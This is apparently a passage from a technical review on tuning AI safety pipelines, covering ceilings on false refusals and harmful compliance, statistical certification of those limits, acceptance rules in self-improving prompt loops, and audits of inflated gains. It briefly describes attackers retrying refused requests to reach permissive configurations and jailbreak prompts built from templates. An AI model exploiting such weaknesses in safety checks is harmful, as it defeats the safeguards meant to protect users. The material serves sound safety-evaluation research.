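Even a well-chosen margin limits only one change at a time. If ten successive candidates each raise the false refusal rate by 1 percentage point, each may be within a 2-point margin of the version it replaces, but together they take the pipeline from refusing 10% of legitimate requests to 20%. A team can prevent this by also testing each candidate against a fixed earlier version, or by setting an absolute ceiling on the false refusal rate.

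## Setting limits on refusals and harm before choosing

A team can also treat safety requirements as constraints, which makes most of a Pareto front irrelevant. For example, it might decide that its pipeline may answer at most 5% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. It then discards every configuration that breaks either limit, however good its task quality, and chooses the one with the best task quality from the rest.

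In the three-configuration example, a 10% ceiling on false refusals rules out A, whose rate was 11%. The incumbent then beats B because its quality is one point higher. An 8% ceiling leaves only B.

Methods differ in how strictly they enforce such limits. A weighted sum sets no limits, so a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. A feasibility filter removes candidates whose measured scores break a limit, then builds a Pareto front from the rest. A certified limit bounds the probability that a configuration passes even though its true rate is too high.

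### How a weighted sum buys quality with harm

A simple weighted sum scores each configuration as task quality minus w times the harmful compliance rate, so w extra points of quality offset one extra point of harmful compliance. The table applies three values of w to invented configurations.

| Configuration | Task quality | Harmful compliance | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 | Score, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
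| Cautious | 70% | 1% | 69 | 67 | 66 |
| Middle | 76% | 4% | 72 | 64 | 60 |
| Permissive | 90% | 7% | 83 | 69 | 62 |

Even when a point of harm counts as much as three points of quality, Permissive ranks first, although it answers seven times as many harmful requests as Cautious. Cautious ranks first once the weight on harm exceeds 3.33.

No weight makes Middle the best choice, because it beats Cautious only if the weight is below 2 and beats Permissive only if the weight is above 4.67. Yet neither of the others dominates it, and it is the best choice under a 5% ceiling on harmful compliance. Middle lies in a concave part of the front, so on a graph it falls below the straight line from Cautious to Permissive, which passes through 80% quality at 4% harm. No weight can select a point below that line.

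The team could obtain that halfway point by sending each request at random to Cautious or Permissive, and the mixture would beat Middle on average. But an attacker who can retry a refused request would soon reach Permissive, so the average understates the risk. The team could instead select Middle directly with a different kind of score. For each configuration, they would measure how far quality falls below 90% and how far harm rises above 0%, multiply the harm gap by 3, and keep the larger number. The scores are 20 for Cautious, 14 for Middle and 21 for Permissive, so the team would choose Middle, which has the lowest score.

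### MoMHa's joint reward

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, used a weighted sum to tune harnesses, which are the Python programs that build prompts, route calls to a model and parse its answers. The reward was

R = accuracy + safety − token cost,

where saving 1,000 tokens per request was worth one point of accuracy. A coding agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier candidates and proposed one change at a time. A new candidate replaced the current best only if its R was strictly higher. In a typical domain, such as mathematics or database queries, about 30 of 100 proposals got as far as this comparison.

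Each domain had 50 items for the search and another 50 for the final test. Three domains measured safety with requests that are harmless for most people but not for a particular user, such as an order for tequila from someone with hepatitis. The safety score was

½ × share of unsafe requests refused + ½ × share of harmless requests answered,

with half credit for partial answers. Leaving those aside, the score is 1 minus the average of the harmful compliance rate and the false refusal rate. A harness that refuses everything scores 0.5, so the search cannot succeed by refusing. But the average hides which error remains. MoMHa's final score of 0.781 could mean 22% of each error, or 44% harmful compliance and no false refusals. A team with a 5% ceiling on harmful compliance couldn't tell from this number whether the harness met it.

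If this score is the safety term in R, one extra point of accuracy offsets two extra points of harmful compliance, as does using 1,000 fewer tokens. An appendix also gives a reward with no safety term and a token penalty ten times as large, so it is unclear which reward produced the results.

The main comparison was with a two-stage search that first improved accuracy, then reduced tokens while keeping accuracy within 2 points. Another appendix instead describes the second stage as a safety stage. The figures are means over 12 models.

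| Measure | Joint reward | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, ten domains | 0.611 | 0.584 |
| Safety, three domains | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Accuracy, seven other domains | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Tokens per item | 572 | 667 |

The paper's per-domain results show a smaller lead for the joint reward. Averaged over the same ten domains, the joint reward scores 61.7% and the two-stage search scores 60.9%. The two-stage search is slightly ahead on the seven accuracy domains, at 55.3% to 54.6%. About four fifths of the joint reward's safety gain comes from one domain, questions about illegal activity. With seven public benchmarks added, the joint reward leads by 1.5 points, but a single mathematics benchmark accounts for all of that lead.

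Mukherjee and Tanjim argue that a two-stage search fixes the structure of the program too early. On fact checking, the two-stage search settled on a design with two model calls and about 1,483 tokens, which the second stage could only trim. The joint search found a design that usually needed one call and used about 536 tokens. This is a reason to avoid optimising in stages, but not to avoid ceilings, because a single-stage search can apply a ceiling to every candidate.

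### What 50 items can resolve

With 50 items, each item counts for 2 percentage points. If a candidate and the current best get different results on 20% of the items, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. If 30 equally good candidates share half of their error variance through the current best, the formula for the best of K candidates implies that the winner's measured gain would exceed its true gain by about 9 points. The strict-improvement rule is a form of greedy acceptance, so it would accept a candidate that saved one token even if accuracy and safety were unchanged.

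The separate test items remove this bias from the final scores, but not the sampling error. The paper's error bars are below 2 points because it divides the spread between the 12 models by the square root of the number of trials, about 600. Dividing by the square root of 12 would make them about seven times as wide. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that all the models answered the same 50 items, or for how much the outcome would vary if the search were run again. That variation may be large. When Mukherjee and Tanjim removed the domain-specific instructions from one safety search, its combined score rose from 0.712 to 0.855. They suggest that the instructions had narrowed the search, but chance could also explain the rise.

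Fifty items are even less adequate for a strict limit on harm. If half of them are unsafe requests, a harness that refuses all 25 could still have a true harmful compliance rate of 11%. A check with a second grader lists only 30 items for two of the three safety domains. If 15 of those are unsafe requests and the harness refuses them all, the true rate could still be 18%.

### Filtering candidates before building a front

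Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, apply limits before they build a front. Their method, FATE, trains tool-using agents on corrected versions of their own failures. For each failed run, the agent proposes eight repairs, and automatic checks score each one from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals, and valid tool use. FATE drops any repair that scores below one of these thresholds:

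| Type of task | Usefulness | Avoiding needless refusals | Valid tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Legitimate request under attack | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmful request | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

FATE sets no threshold for security and uses the security score only after filtering, when it builds a Pareto front from the remaining repairs on all four scores. It then favours repairs on the front with a high weighted sum, after subtracting a penalty for the largest weighted shortfall. The thresholds therefore stop the search for safety from destroying usefulness, but they do not limit harm, so a useful repair with poor security can pass the filter and stay on the front.

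Moving the thresholds changed the trade-off in the trained agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Thresholds | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 58.6% | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| Default | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |
| Strict | 51.8% | 33.4% | 10.9% |

Strict thresholds made the agent safer but less useful, even though one of them sets a minimum for usefulness. Yin and colleagues suggest that overly strict thresholds leave too little variety among the repairs. Selecting repairs for security alone gave worse results than the default on all three measures (55.2%, 28.6% and 14.1%), which supports keeping the objectives separate. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these comparisons. Because FATE filters training examples, its results don't show how well a filter would choose between whole pipelines.

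FATE's thresholds, like MOAE's tolerated degradation, don't account for measurement error. A pipeline that wrongly refuses 6% of legitimate requests in the long run will pass a 5% ceiling about a third of the time when tested on 200 such requests, by refusing 10 or fewer. If a search produces ten such pipelines with independent measurement errors, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass.

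### Certifying a limit

To certify a limit, a team tries to reject the hypothesis that the pipeline exceeds it. Suppose a pipeline refuses none of 59 legitimate prompts that the team drew independently. If its underlying rate of false refusals were above 5%, the probability of seeing no refusals would be below 0.95⁵⁹, which is 0.048. The team can therefore certify a rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 prompts, the bound would be 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 cutoff.

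Zero failures on n prompts certify that the failure rate is at most α, with error probability at most δ, if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. The same calculation applies to harmful compliance, using harmful prompts. The last column of the table below shows how many prompts each configuration needs if the team tests 48 configurations and wants a 95% chance that every certificate is correct.

| Limit | Prompts needed, one configuration | Prompts needed, 48 configurations |
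|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 134 |
| 1% | 299 | 684 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,864 |

For a 5% limit on one configuration, an exact binomial test needs 93 prompts if one of them fails, considerably more than if none do.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for choosing among many configurations:

1. The team fixes the limit α and the permitted error probability δ.
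2. For each configuration, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the true rate exceeds α.
3. It applies a correction for multiple tests, so that the probability of certifying even one configuration that breaks the limit is at most δ.
4. It chooses any configuration from the certified set. If the set is empty, it abstains.

The procedure makes no assumption about how the model works. Its standard p-value also handles graded scores between 0 and 1, but using it can require more prompts than the binomial test. With no failures the p-value reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, but with one failure a 5% limit requires 113 prompts, compared with 93 for the binomial test. A team with yes-or-no results can use the binomial test instead, because the procedure works with any valid p-value.

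If there are several limits, the team uses the largest of a configuration's p-values, so the configuration has to pass every test. The guarantee covers all the certified configurations at once, so the team can use the same data to pick the one with the best task quality without weakening the guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover task quality, and the chosen configuration's measured quality will still tend to be higher than its true quality.

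The last column of the table uses the simplest correction, Bonferroni, which tests each of N configurations at level δ/N. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which orders the configurations before looking at the test data, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. This procedure can certify a bad configuration only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. A single harm filter has a natural order, from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, but a mixture of prompts, filters and routing rules does not.

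### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn the order from data. They developed the method to speed up language models without losing too much accuracy, but the same steps apply to a safety pipeline:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On one part, measure every configuration and build the Pareto front over all the objectives, including those without limits.
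3. On that same part, compute each front member's p-value for the limits, and put the members in order from smallest to largest.
4. On the other part, test the members in that order at level δ and stop at the first failure.
5. Choose among the certified members using the objectives without limits, such as task quality.

In this invented example, the limits are 10% for false refusals and 5% for harmful compliance, and the second part of the data contains 400 legitimate and 400 harmful requests. At the 5% significance level, a configuration passes if it refuses at most 29 of the legitimate requests and answers at most 12 of the harmful ones.

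| Place in order | False refusals | Harmful answers | Task quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 74% | Certified |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | 79% | Certified |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 81% | Certified |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 86% | Fails, testing stops |
| 5 | 28 | 12 | 83% | Not tested |

The team chooses the third configuration. The fifth would also have passed and has better quality, but it comes after a failure. A bad order can therefore make the team miss its best option. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies Pareto Testing to locating sounds, notes that a good order is hard to find when the set of configurations is large and has little structure. When several certified configurations remain, its method keeps those that are Pareto-optimal on the objectives without limits.

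Noise in the first part of the data can put a poor configuration on the front or leave a good one out. This makes the search less efficient, but it can't invalidate the certificates, because they depend only on the second part. Splitting the data does leave the team with fewer prompts for each step.

### Objections to fixed limits

Any particular limit is somewhat arbitrary. Under a 5% ceiling, a harmful compliance rate of 4.9% passes and 5.1% fails, although the difference is unimportant. The weights in a weighted sum are just as arbitrary and harder to discuss. A manager or a regulator can say whether answering one harmful request in twenty is tolerable, but few people could say whether a point of harm is worth three points of quality or four. Setting the limit as a margin relative to the incumbent avoids choosing an absolute number, but it assumes that the incumbent's rate is an acceptable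 starting point.

The team can also postpone choosing a limit without losing the guarantee. If it computes an upper confidence bound on each rate for every candidate and divides the error probability δ among all the bounds, then all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The team can then compare how much quality it would lose under each possible limit before choosing one. This usually takes more data than testing candidates in a good order against a single limit.

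It is also possible that no candidate will pass. In the three-configuration example, a configuration tested on 200 requests must wrongly refuse at most 12 to be certified under a 10% ceiling on false refusals, and even B refused 14. Either no configuration meets the limit, or the test was too small to show that one does. If B's true rate is 7%, it would pass a 200-request test only about 35% of the time, and the team would need roughly 560 requests to give it an 80% chance. If the team chooses none of the candidates, it still has to decide what to deploy, since the incumbent hasn't passed.

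*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) applies the limit to each prompt and always includes a safe refusal among the possible answers, so at least one option meets the limit. The method estimates how much more helpful and how much riskier each answer is than the refusal. It then finds the mixture of answers that maximizes expected helpfulness while keeping total extra risk under a cap. If no substantive answer is feasible, the system refuses. The method had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

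A per-prompt cap also addresses a weakness of limits on averages, which is that a pipeline can meet a 5% ceiling while answering every harmful request of some rare kind. But the cap applies to estimated risk. By default, the estimates come from asking the model itself whether an answer is harmful, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat them as noisy. Refusal is always available only because the method has no ceiling on false refusals. A team that limits both errors can still find that every option breaks one of the limits.

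Certificates also depend on how the team collected and graded its prompts. If the 59 prompts are paraphrases of ten requests, and the pipeline treats all versions of a request alike, the team has only ten independent results. Zero refusals then rule out only refusal rates above 26%. If the grader detects one harmful answer in five and raises no false alarms, a certified 5% limit on flagged answers allows a true harmful rate of up to 25%. If the grader instead wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, even a pipeline that never complies with a harmful request would almost never pass a 5% limit.

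Even with a perfect grader, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the test prompts came from, and it can fail when requests change. A team can sample legitimate requests from recent traffic, so it can renew the guarantee on false refusals by testing on new samples. Harmful requests are harder to sample because attackers choose them to get past the pipeline. The guaranteed limit on harm therefore applies only to a known set of attacks, which the team has to name when it reports the limit.

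## Whether stricter acceptance rules improve the final pipeline

Two studies tested whether stricter acceptance rules lead to a better pipeline after many rounds, and they reached different conclusions. ZayxShawn found that PACE, the betting test described earlier, kept a real improvement and almost no other changes, while greedy acceptance let in many useless ones. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Both studies optimised a single accuracy score, so their results apply to refusals or harmful compliance only by analogy.

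### PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to the system prompt, and the acceptance rule compared the new prompt with the old one on the same 40 problems. A separate audit set of 120 problems then showed whether each accepted edit had helped. ZayxShawn calls an accepted edit false if accuracy on the audit set did not rise, and harmful if it fell.

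In the controlled experiment, the system prompt started with an instruction that badly reduced accuracy. The proposer could remove it, so each run offered one large improvement among many edits of little value. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain, points (standard deviation between runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 (3) |
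| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 (4) |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 (30) |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 (4) |

With the 1.5B model, greedy acceptance reached the same final accuracy as PACE despite its false edits. With the 3B model it ended 20 points lower, but over five runs that difference has a standard error of about 14 points. ZayxShawn therefore claims that PACE makes the outcome more reliable, not that it raises average accuracy. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stops early. A paired test on a fixed number of problems matched PACE's accuracy on both models, so these runs support paired testing more than they support betting.

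Some of the "false" edits may have been small improvements. If two prompts get different results on 10% of problems, the audit has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it would label a true 2-point gain as false about a quarter of the time.

PACE improved results less than greedy acceptance did when the planted gain was smaller. ZayxShawn repeated the 1.5B experiment with a milder bad instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. Greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14, although 17% of the edits accepted greedily were harmful.

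The other experiment had no planted improvement and sampled the model's answers at temperature 0.7, which made the scores noisier. Over three runs per model, greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those acceptances were false. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, the 1.5B model lost 3.1 (with a standard deviation of 7.0 between runs), and the 3B model lost none. PACE accepted less than one edit per run and stayed within about a point of the starting accuracy. Results were similar on a second arithmetic task and a science quiz. However, a rule that rejected every edit would have done as well as PACE, because there were few real improvements to find.

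### Hu and Tang's pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the runs began. They tested four settings: a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) and GSM8K, and a 7B model on TREC. In each run, the model rewrote its own one-sentence instruction for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. Each run used one selection set throughout and drew its failure examples from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They ran each rule eight times per setting and measured the results on 600 held-out items.

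The table combines the four settings, so each row covers 32 runs. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

| Selection items | Rule | Average held-out gain, points | Changes accepted | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Greedy | 7.1 | 69 | 19 |
| 16 | Select-then-confirm | 5.5 | 31 | 5 |
| 16 | Pilot-calibrated Bayes threshold | 5.0 | 50 | 15 |
| 16 | McNemar test at 5% | 2.0 | 3 | 0 |
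| 64 | Greedy | 9.3 | 111 | 34 |
| 64 | Select-then-confirm | 8.6 | 60 | 16 |
| 64 | Pilot-calibrated Bayes threshold | 8.1 | 82 | 25 |
| 64 | McNemar test at 5% | 7.7 | 28 | 5 |
| 256 | Greedy | 11.8 | 150 | 49 |

With 16 items, the pilot-calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). Neither pooled difference is significant. The McNemar test had the largest losses, 7.4 points on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. Results varied by setting. On GSM8K with 64 items, for example, the McNemar test gained 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1.

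The counts of accepted changes help explain the averages. With 16 items, select-then-confirm accepted a smaller share of harmful changes than greedy acceptance (16% against 28%), which agrees with ZayxShawn's result. But it accepted only 26 changes that did no harm, against 50 for greedy acceptance. Missing improvements hurt the stricter rule's final pipeline more than accepting harmful changes hurt greedy acceptance's.

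Hu and Tang calculate that their pooled comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point advantage for the pilot-calibrated rule. The upper end of the interval for that rule's advantage is 0.1 points, and for select-then-confirm it is about 0.8, so a large average benefit from either rule is unlikely on these tasks. The results for separate settings are less informative, because the comparison could have missed an advantage of several points in some of them.

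The pre-registered runs did not include PACE. Hu and Tang tried a related betting test whose bets adapt to the data, in exploratory runs with three seeds each. On TREC with the 1.5B model and 16 items, the test accepted nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the test gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

PACE's published rule was tested only on isolated decisions, each with freshly drawn items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points per decision on average, PACE gained 0.02 and the pilot-calibrated rule gained 0.28. Stricter acceptance helped on isolated decisions, but the benefit did not carry over to whole runs.

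### More selection items or more search

A larger selection set made the scores much more accurate. With greedy acceptance, the final configuration's score was inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The effect on true performance depended on the task. On TREC, the held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the 1.5B model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the 7B model. The gain rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, which is not significant, and stayed near zero on Banking77. In the 16-item Banking77 runs, selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

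Scoring each candidate on 256 items takes 16 times as many evaluations as scoring it on 16, which leaves fewer for new candidates. Hu and Tang examined this trade-off with GEPA. They gave each version 2,250 evaluations, using a 4B model for the task and a 27B model to write the prompts. The figures are means over five runs.

| Task | Validation items | Candidates in the pool | Reported gain, points | Held-out gain, points |
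|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The size of the validation set had no clear effect on the real gain but a large effect on the reported gain. With 16 items, GEPA's reported gain exceeded its real gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 points on Banking77. The pattern was the same with a budget of 1,000 evaluations. Although the versions had equal evaluation budgets, the 16-item version called the prompt-writing model more than ten times as often as the 256-item version.

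MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, writes all its candidate instructions before choosing among them, so a larger validation set doesn't reduce the number of candidates. Hu and Tang gave it 16 instructions and 24 trials. Increasing the validation set from 16 items to 256 raised the held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, with an improvement in all five seeds. On Banking77, the prompts chosen with 16 items had a reported gain of 5 points but were actually 1.6 points worse than the original, while those chosen with 256 items gained 0.1 points. The larger set improved the choice but used 16 times as many evaluations.

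More accurate scoring therefore helped on TREC when the pool of candidates stayed the same. In GEPA's equal-budget runs, having fewer candidates seems to have cancelled that benefit. In their own loop, Hu and Tang also varied how they split 256 evaluations per round, from one candidate on 256 items to 16 candidates on 16 items each. The differences in results were too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

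Small evaluation sets seem riskier when the starting prompt is already good. Hu and Tang restarted their greedy loop from a competent TREC instruction, using Qwen3.5-4B, and only 5% of the rewrites improved on it. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points, but held-out performance fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added half of those runs after seeing the first results, and neither half alone showed a significant difference in held-out gain between the two set sizes.

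Most safety teams are refining a pipeline that already works. Strict rules ought to help most when nearly every proposal is harmful, but Hu and Tang did not run any of the stricter rules starting from such a pipeline.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The improvements tested in the two studies differed greatly in size. The gain that ZayxShawn planted for the 1.5B model was 57 points, or about 23 more wins than losses on 40 problems, and PACE needs only eight wins in a row. An 18-point gain would give about seven more wins than losses, which is near PACE's limit. In Hu and Tang's exploratory TREC runs, where Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions, the first rewrite gained 5 to 7 points on average, or about one extra correct answer on 16 items.

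The number of improvements also differed. In the planted experiment, a rule could get the full benefit by accepting one edit and then stopping. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models in Hu and Tang's greedy runs made only 38% to 54% of their final gain in the first round, and the rest came from later changes. A rule that misses most modest improvements therefore loses much more on TREC.

Low statistical power may explain much of the disagreement. Greedy acceptance beat the McNemar test by 5.1 points with 16 items but by only 1.6 with 64. The stricter test might catch up or move ahead with several hundred items, but Hu and Tang ran only greedy acceptance with 256 items.

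Another possible reason is the lock-in effect mentioned earlier, in which an incumbent's lucky score makes it hard to replace. In the second half of the 16-item greedy runs, the incumbent's inflation averaged 13.6 points above its starting value. A new candidate without this luck would have to be nearly 14 points better to tie. If this effect is the reason, greedy acceptance becomes strict on its own after a few rounds, and an additional test mostly blocks good changes.

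Lock-in remains a hypothesis. One piece of evidence for it is that, with 16 items, changes accepted against a previously selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points predicted by the model that assumes fresh items. Hu and Tang also drew new selection items in every round, which removes the lock-in barrier. Greedy acceptance then took 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and its average held-out gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. But this was a single exploratory setting, and the fresh-item runs also had fewer valid candidates per round.

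A difference in lock-in might also explain why greedy acceptance accepted so many edits in ZayxShawn's noisy experiment. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per item and kept the result, so a lucky score persisted. If ZayxShawn's loop sampled the incumbent's answers again in each round, the incumbent would have lost part of any lucky advantage each time. The PACE paper does not specify whether greedy acceptance reused the old score.

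### Audits of other self-improving systems

Three audits from 2026 show how easily a self-improvement loop can appear to work. None of them compares acceptance rules, so they can't show which of the two studies is right.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic rewriting of agent harnesses. The study split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for finding new harnesses, 10 for choosing one and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, the chosen harness raised the success rate by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged for GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini, an average change of about zero.

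Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but their results could also mean that the search found little improvement. In a separate experiment that used the same tasks for searching and scoring, the success rate of single attempts rose by only 2.1 points. The test is also small. Each of its 34 tasks is worth 2.9 points, and running each task twice only partly reduces the noise.

The same audit found large benefits in long games. When Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its whole harness while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. However, each harness adapted to the game it was scored on, whereas a safety team needs a configuration that works on new requests.

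In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two methods for having web-browsing agents write lessons into a memory after each task. One method, ReasoningBank, raised the success rate on WebArena by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.23). With the tasks shuffled, it lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The spread between repeated runs increased in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, although three runs per combination give only a rough estimate of spread.

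These agents stored lessons without checking whether the lessons improved later performance. Some lessons were to use programming interfaces, although the agent receiving them could only use a browser. This is a reason to test changes before keeping them, but it doesn't show how strict the test should be.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited a model that trained on its own answers to mathematics problems, using an untrained copy as a control. When they scored the untrained copy twice with one answer per problem, it appeared to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6. With 128 answers per problem, only one problem changed status. A team could check its acceptance rule the same way by submitting an unchanged copy of the incumbent as a candidate and counting how often the rule accepts it.

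The audit also measured safety on a small scale. With 10 prompts, self-training appeared to reduce refusals by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats of the 50-prompt test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which is far too imprecise for a safety guardrail.

### An experiment with refusals and harm

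These results are hard to extend to a safety pipeline because the permissive rules differ. Greedy acceptance on one score rejects about half of the single changes that have no effect, whereas a three-objective archive can keep most of them. Hu and Tang's results therefore don't show that keeping every apparent trade-off is harmless, and ZayxShawn's don't show that stricter rules would improve the final trade-off between quality, refusals and harm.

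An experiment that could settle the matter would start some runs from a one-sentence system prompt and others from a well-tuned pipeline. A language model would propose natural changes, using failures from a separate pool. The runs would compare four rules:

- keep every candidate that looks non-dominated;
- accept a candidate if its measured quality rises and neither of its measured error rates does;
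- accept a candidate if it passes a superiority test on quality and non-inferiority tests on false refusals and harmful compliance;
- reject everything, as a control.

At the end of each run, the experimenters would choose the configuration with the highest measured quality among those with both error rates under fixed ceilings. They would then compare the chosen configurations on held-out tasks, legitimate requests and harmful requests, and report the three results separately.

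Comparing selection sets of 300 and 1,200 items per objective would show how much the effect of stricter rules depends on statistical power. Suppose a candidate has the same true harmful compliance rate as the incumbent but gets different results on 2% of harmful requests. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level with a margin of 1 percentage point would pass it about a third of the time with 300 requests and 79% of the time with 1,200. With the same evaluation budget, the smaller sets would allow four times as many candidates, so the comparison would also test the trade-off between trying more candidates and scoring each one more precisely.

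The final measurements need more data than any of the studies above used. If two final pipelines differ on 4% of harmful requests, 3,000 held-out requests give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference, compared with 2.8 points for 50 requests. The experiment also needs many runs. In Hu and Tang's study, the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so detecting a 2-point difference in quality with 80% power would take about 75 pairs. Twenty rounds of four candidates, each scored on 300 items for each of the three objectives, require 72,000 responses per run, or 5.4 million for 75 runs. With that many responses, the experimenters would probably have to use a small open model.

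Half of the runs should reuse the same selection items every round, and half should draw new ones. If greedy acceptance is cautious because incumbents got lucky scores, the stricter rule should have a larger advantage with new items than with reused ones.

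## What a held-out set can establish about a selected front

After tuning, a team may want to know how good its chosen configuration is, how good its tuning procedure is on average, or whether the trade-offs on its observed front are real. A held-out set can help with each question, but what the team has to score depends on the question.

| Question | What the team estimates | What it has to score |
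|---|---|---|
| How good is this configuration? | The true rates of one configuration, chosen in advance | That configuration and the incumbent, on unused items |
| How good is the tuning procedure? | The average true result of running the whole search again | The results of several complete searches, each with newly drawn tuning data |
| Is the front real? | The true rates of every configuration on it | Every member of the front, on the same unused items |

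In all three cases, whoever proposes or chooses candidates must not see the held-out items or their scores beforehand. This includes a language model that rewrites prompts.

### Auditing one configuration

The check that needs the fewest evaluations is to score the starting and final configurations on a few unused items and take the difference. Hu and Tang tried this on their self-improvement runs after 19 rounds. When the search used 16 selection items, its own scores overstated the real gain by 10.8 points on average. An audit with 64 unused items removed this bias and reduced the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number budgeted for scoring candidates during the search.

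The table shows the root-mean-square error in points for three sizes of selection set.

| Source of the estimate | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

When the search used 256 selection items, its own scores were more accurate than either of the larger audits. Those scores were biased upward by 1.8 points, but a small audit adds more random error than that. A small audit is therefore most useful after a search that used few items.

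Even then, a single audit gives little information about a single run. The average real gain in the 16-item runs was 6.2 points, about the same size as the audit's error. The errors in the table are consistent with a per-item variance of about 0.17 in the difference between the two configurations. At that variance, a team would need about 430 items to reduce the standard error to 2 points. Changes in rare failures are even harder to measure. If the true rate of harmful compliance falls from 4% to 2%, and the two pipelines differ on 4% of harmful prompts, an audit with 64 harmful prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points.

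Hu and Tang also tested a correction that needs no new items. It uses the search's logs to estimate how much of each winner's lead over its rivals is luck, and shrinks the lead accordingly. With 16 selection items, this reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the error was still 10.7 points. The correction can't remove an error that all candidates in a run share, so it undercorrected on some tasks and overcorrected on others.

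### Keeping the held-out items separate

Items with different numbers can still have the same content. Hu and Tang found 12 questions in their TREC held-out set whose exact text also appeared in the pool used for tuning. At most two of the 600 held-out questions overlapped with the tuning data in any one run, and removing all 12 left the conclusions unchanged. A set of jailbreak prompts could overlap much more, because many of them are rewordings of a few templates. To prevent this, the team should keep all prompts from the same template on the same side of the split.

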